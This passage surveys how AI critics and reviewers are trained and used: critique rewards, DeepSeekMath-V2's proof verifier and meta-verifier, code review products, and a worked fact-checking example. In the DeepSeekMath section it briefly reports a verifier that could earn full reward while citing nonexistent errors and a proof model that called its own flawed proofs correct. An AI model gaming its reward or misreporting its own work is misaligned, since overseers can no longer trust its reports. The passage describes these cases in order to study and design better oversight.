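A criticism that raters like may still not help the author model improve its answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore reward a critic when its criticism leads to better revisions. The author model writes five revisions using the same criticism, and a judge model compares each with the first answer twice, once in each order. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. The reward is the average of the ten scores, so seven wins, one tie and two losses give 0.75.

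The table gives the average accuracy of five Llama models after revision, in per cent. The three critics are versions of Llama 3 8B.

| | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Academic questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 17.1 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 27.7 |
| Revision without a critic | 22.9 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 29.6 |
| Untrained critic | 25.4 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 25.5 |
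| Critic trained on preferred criticisms | 21.9 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| Critic trained on resulting revisions | 32.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 30.1 |

Training the critic on a judge's preferences between criticisms hardly helped, but training it on the resulting revisions helped a great deal in mathematics. On the graduate-level questions, the best critic beat revision without a critic by only half a point, perhaps because both models lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. All these models are small and old, and a stronger model's answers would contain fewer easy errors to repair.

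Human ratings confirmed that how much people like a criticism can differ from how much it improves the revision. People preferred the trained critic's comments in 66.0 per cent of cases and those of the much larger Llama 3 70B in 15.5 per cent. They preferred the revisions based on the trained critic's comments in 43.0 per cent of cases and those based on Llama's in 23.5 per cent.

### Generating, checking and revising proofs

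Mathematics offers a clear example of a trained reviewer that succeeds without outside sources. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had marked 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps or 0 for a fatal flaw. If the expert's mark was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

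1 − |s′ − s|

Under this scheme, a verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0, cite an error that wasn't there, and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second reviewer, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so part of it could reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

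The model that wrote the proofs had a familiar weakness. When it wrote and reviewed a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed this by rewarding an honest self-review as well as a good proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × self-review score

The self-review score depends on how close the model's own mark is to the verifier's and on whether the faults the model reports are real.

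| Proof | What the model writes about it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | It is complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | It has these gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | It is complete | at most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | It has this flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | It is complete | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns more than denying it, and repairing it earns more still.

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reviews of each. It picks the 64 best-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight reviews, preferring those that report faults, and writes a revision for every pair. The process stops when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the system's proofs from two competitions. On the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. It also solved five of the six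 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The same model did all the writing and reviewing in these searches, so a reviewer doesn't need different weights to be useful. But the result depended on thousands of reviews per problem and on a subject where a careful reader can find a false step from the text alone.

### Review products in use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

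OpenAI deliberately accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. The aim was to make comments whose expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth checking if it has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75 per cent.

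Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46 per cent on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53 per cent on human-written changes. With a small computing budget, the reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain this, although the bugs in the two kinds of code may simply differ in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

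Anthropic's code review product runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel and then check the reported bugs to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. Its engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect, but the true false-alarm rate may be higher because busy engineers may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, and a person still decides whether to approve the change.

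None of these figures is a catch rate, because that would require a list of all the bugs, including the ones nobody found. They also don't measure how often a reviewer complains about correct code. Imbue (2026), which makes a competing reviewer, tested this on 15 programming tasks whose solutions passed every test. Its reviewer reported problems in 8 of them, but six of the problems were requests for more tests, which may be useful even when the code works. Imbue describes cases where acting on a review broke working code as "rare but real". In another task, a review by Claude led to repairs that fixed the one failing test out of 23.

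In Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, one model writes a report and a second model checks its sources, looks for gaps and produces an improved version. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that on 100 research tasks, this version gained 2.58 points in factual accuracy, 3.33 in breadth and depth, and 3.04 in presentation over the single-model version. GPT-5.2 graded the reports and may have favoured text from its own family, since the system uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also didn't compare the reviewer with a second pass by the first model.

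### A worked review

The Clinton example shows how these methods can work together. A user asks for a politician born in New York City, and the author model answers "Hillary Clinton". The review could go as follows.

1. A model splits the answer into claims: Hillary Clinton is a politician, and Hillary Clinton was born in New York City. Each claim contains her full name, so a reviewer can check it without seeing the rest of the conversation.
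2. A new instance receives only the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and access to a search engine. It doesn't see the original answer. Its instructions are to open a reliable biography, copy the sentence that gives the birthplace, and answer "unknown" if it can't find one.
3. The instance returns "Chicago", with the sentence and the address of the page. An ordinary program confirms that the page exists and contains the sentence.
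4. A reviewer compares the claim with the sentence and chooses right, wrong or unknown. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses these three verdicts and requires the reviewer to record its source, an excerpt and its reasoning. Here the verdict is "wrong".

Step 4 needs a model because the words may not match. A biography of Donald Trump may give his birthplace as Queens, and a program that looked for "New York City" would wrongly report an error. The reviewer also needs the user's original question for this step, or it might accept the defence that Clinton is a New York politician.

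After the verdict, asking the author model to revise its answer suits this case better than simply asking the question again, because the sentence from the biography gives the model a reason to change its answer. The prompt should present that sentence as outside evidence and ask for a correction of the specific claim. The replacement then goes through the same four steps, where "Michael Bloomberg" would fail and "Donald Trump" would pass.

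The system should give the user the new answer, a link to the source, and an explicit retraction, such as "Hillary Clinton was a wrong answer; she was born in Chicago". If the search finds nothing reliable, the verdict is "unknown", and the system should withhold the answer or pass it to a person with any evidence it found.
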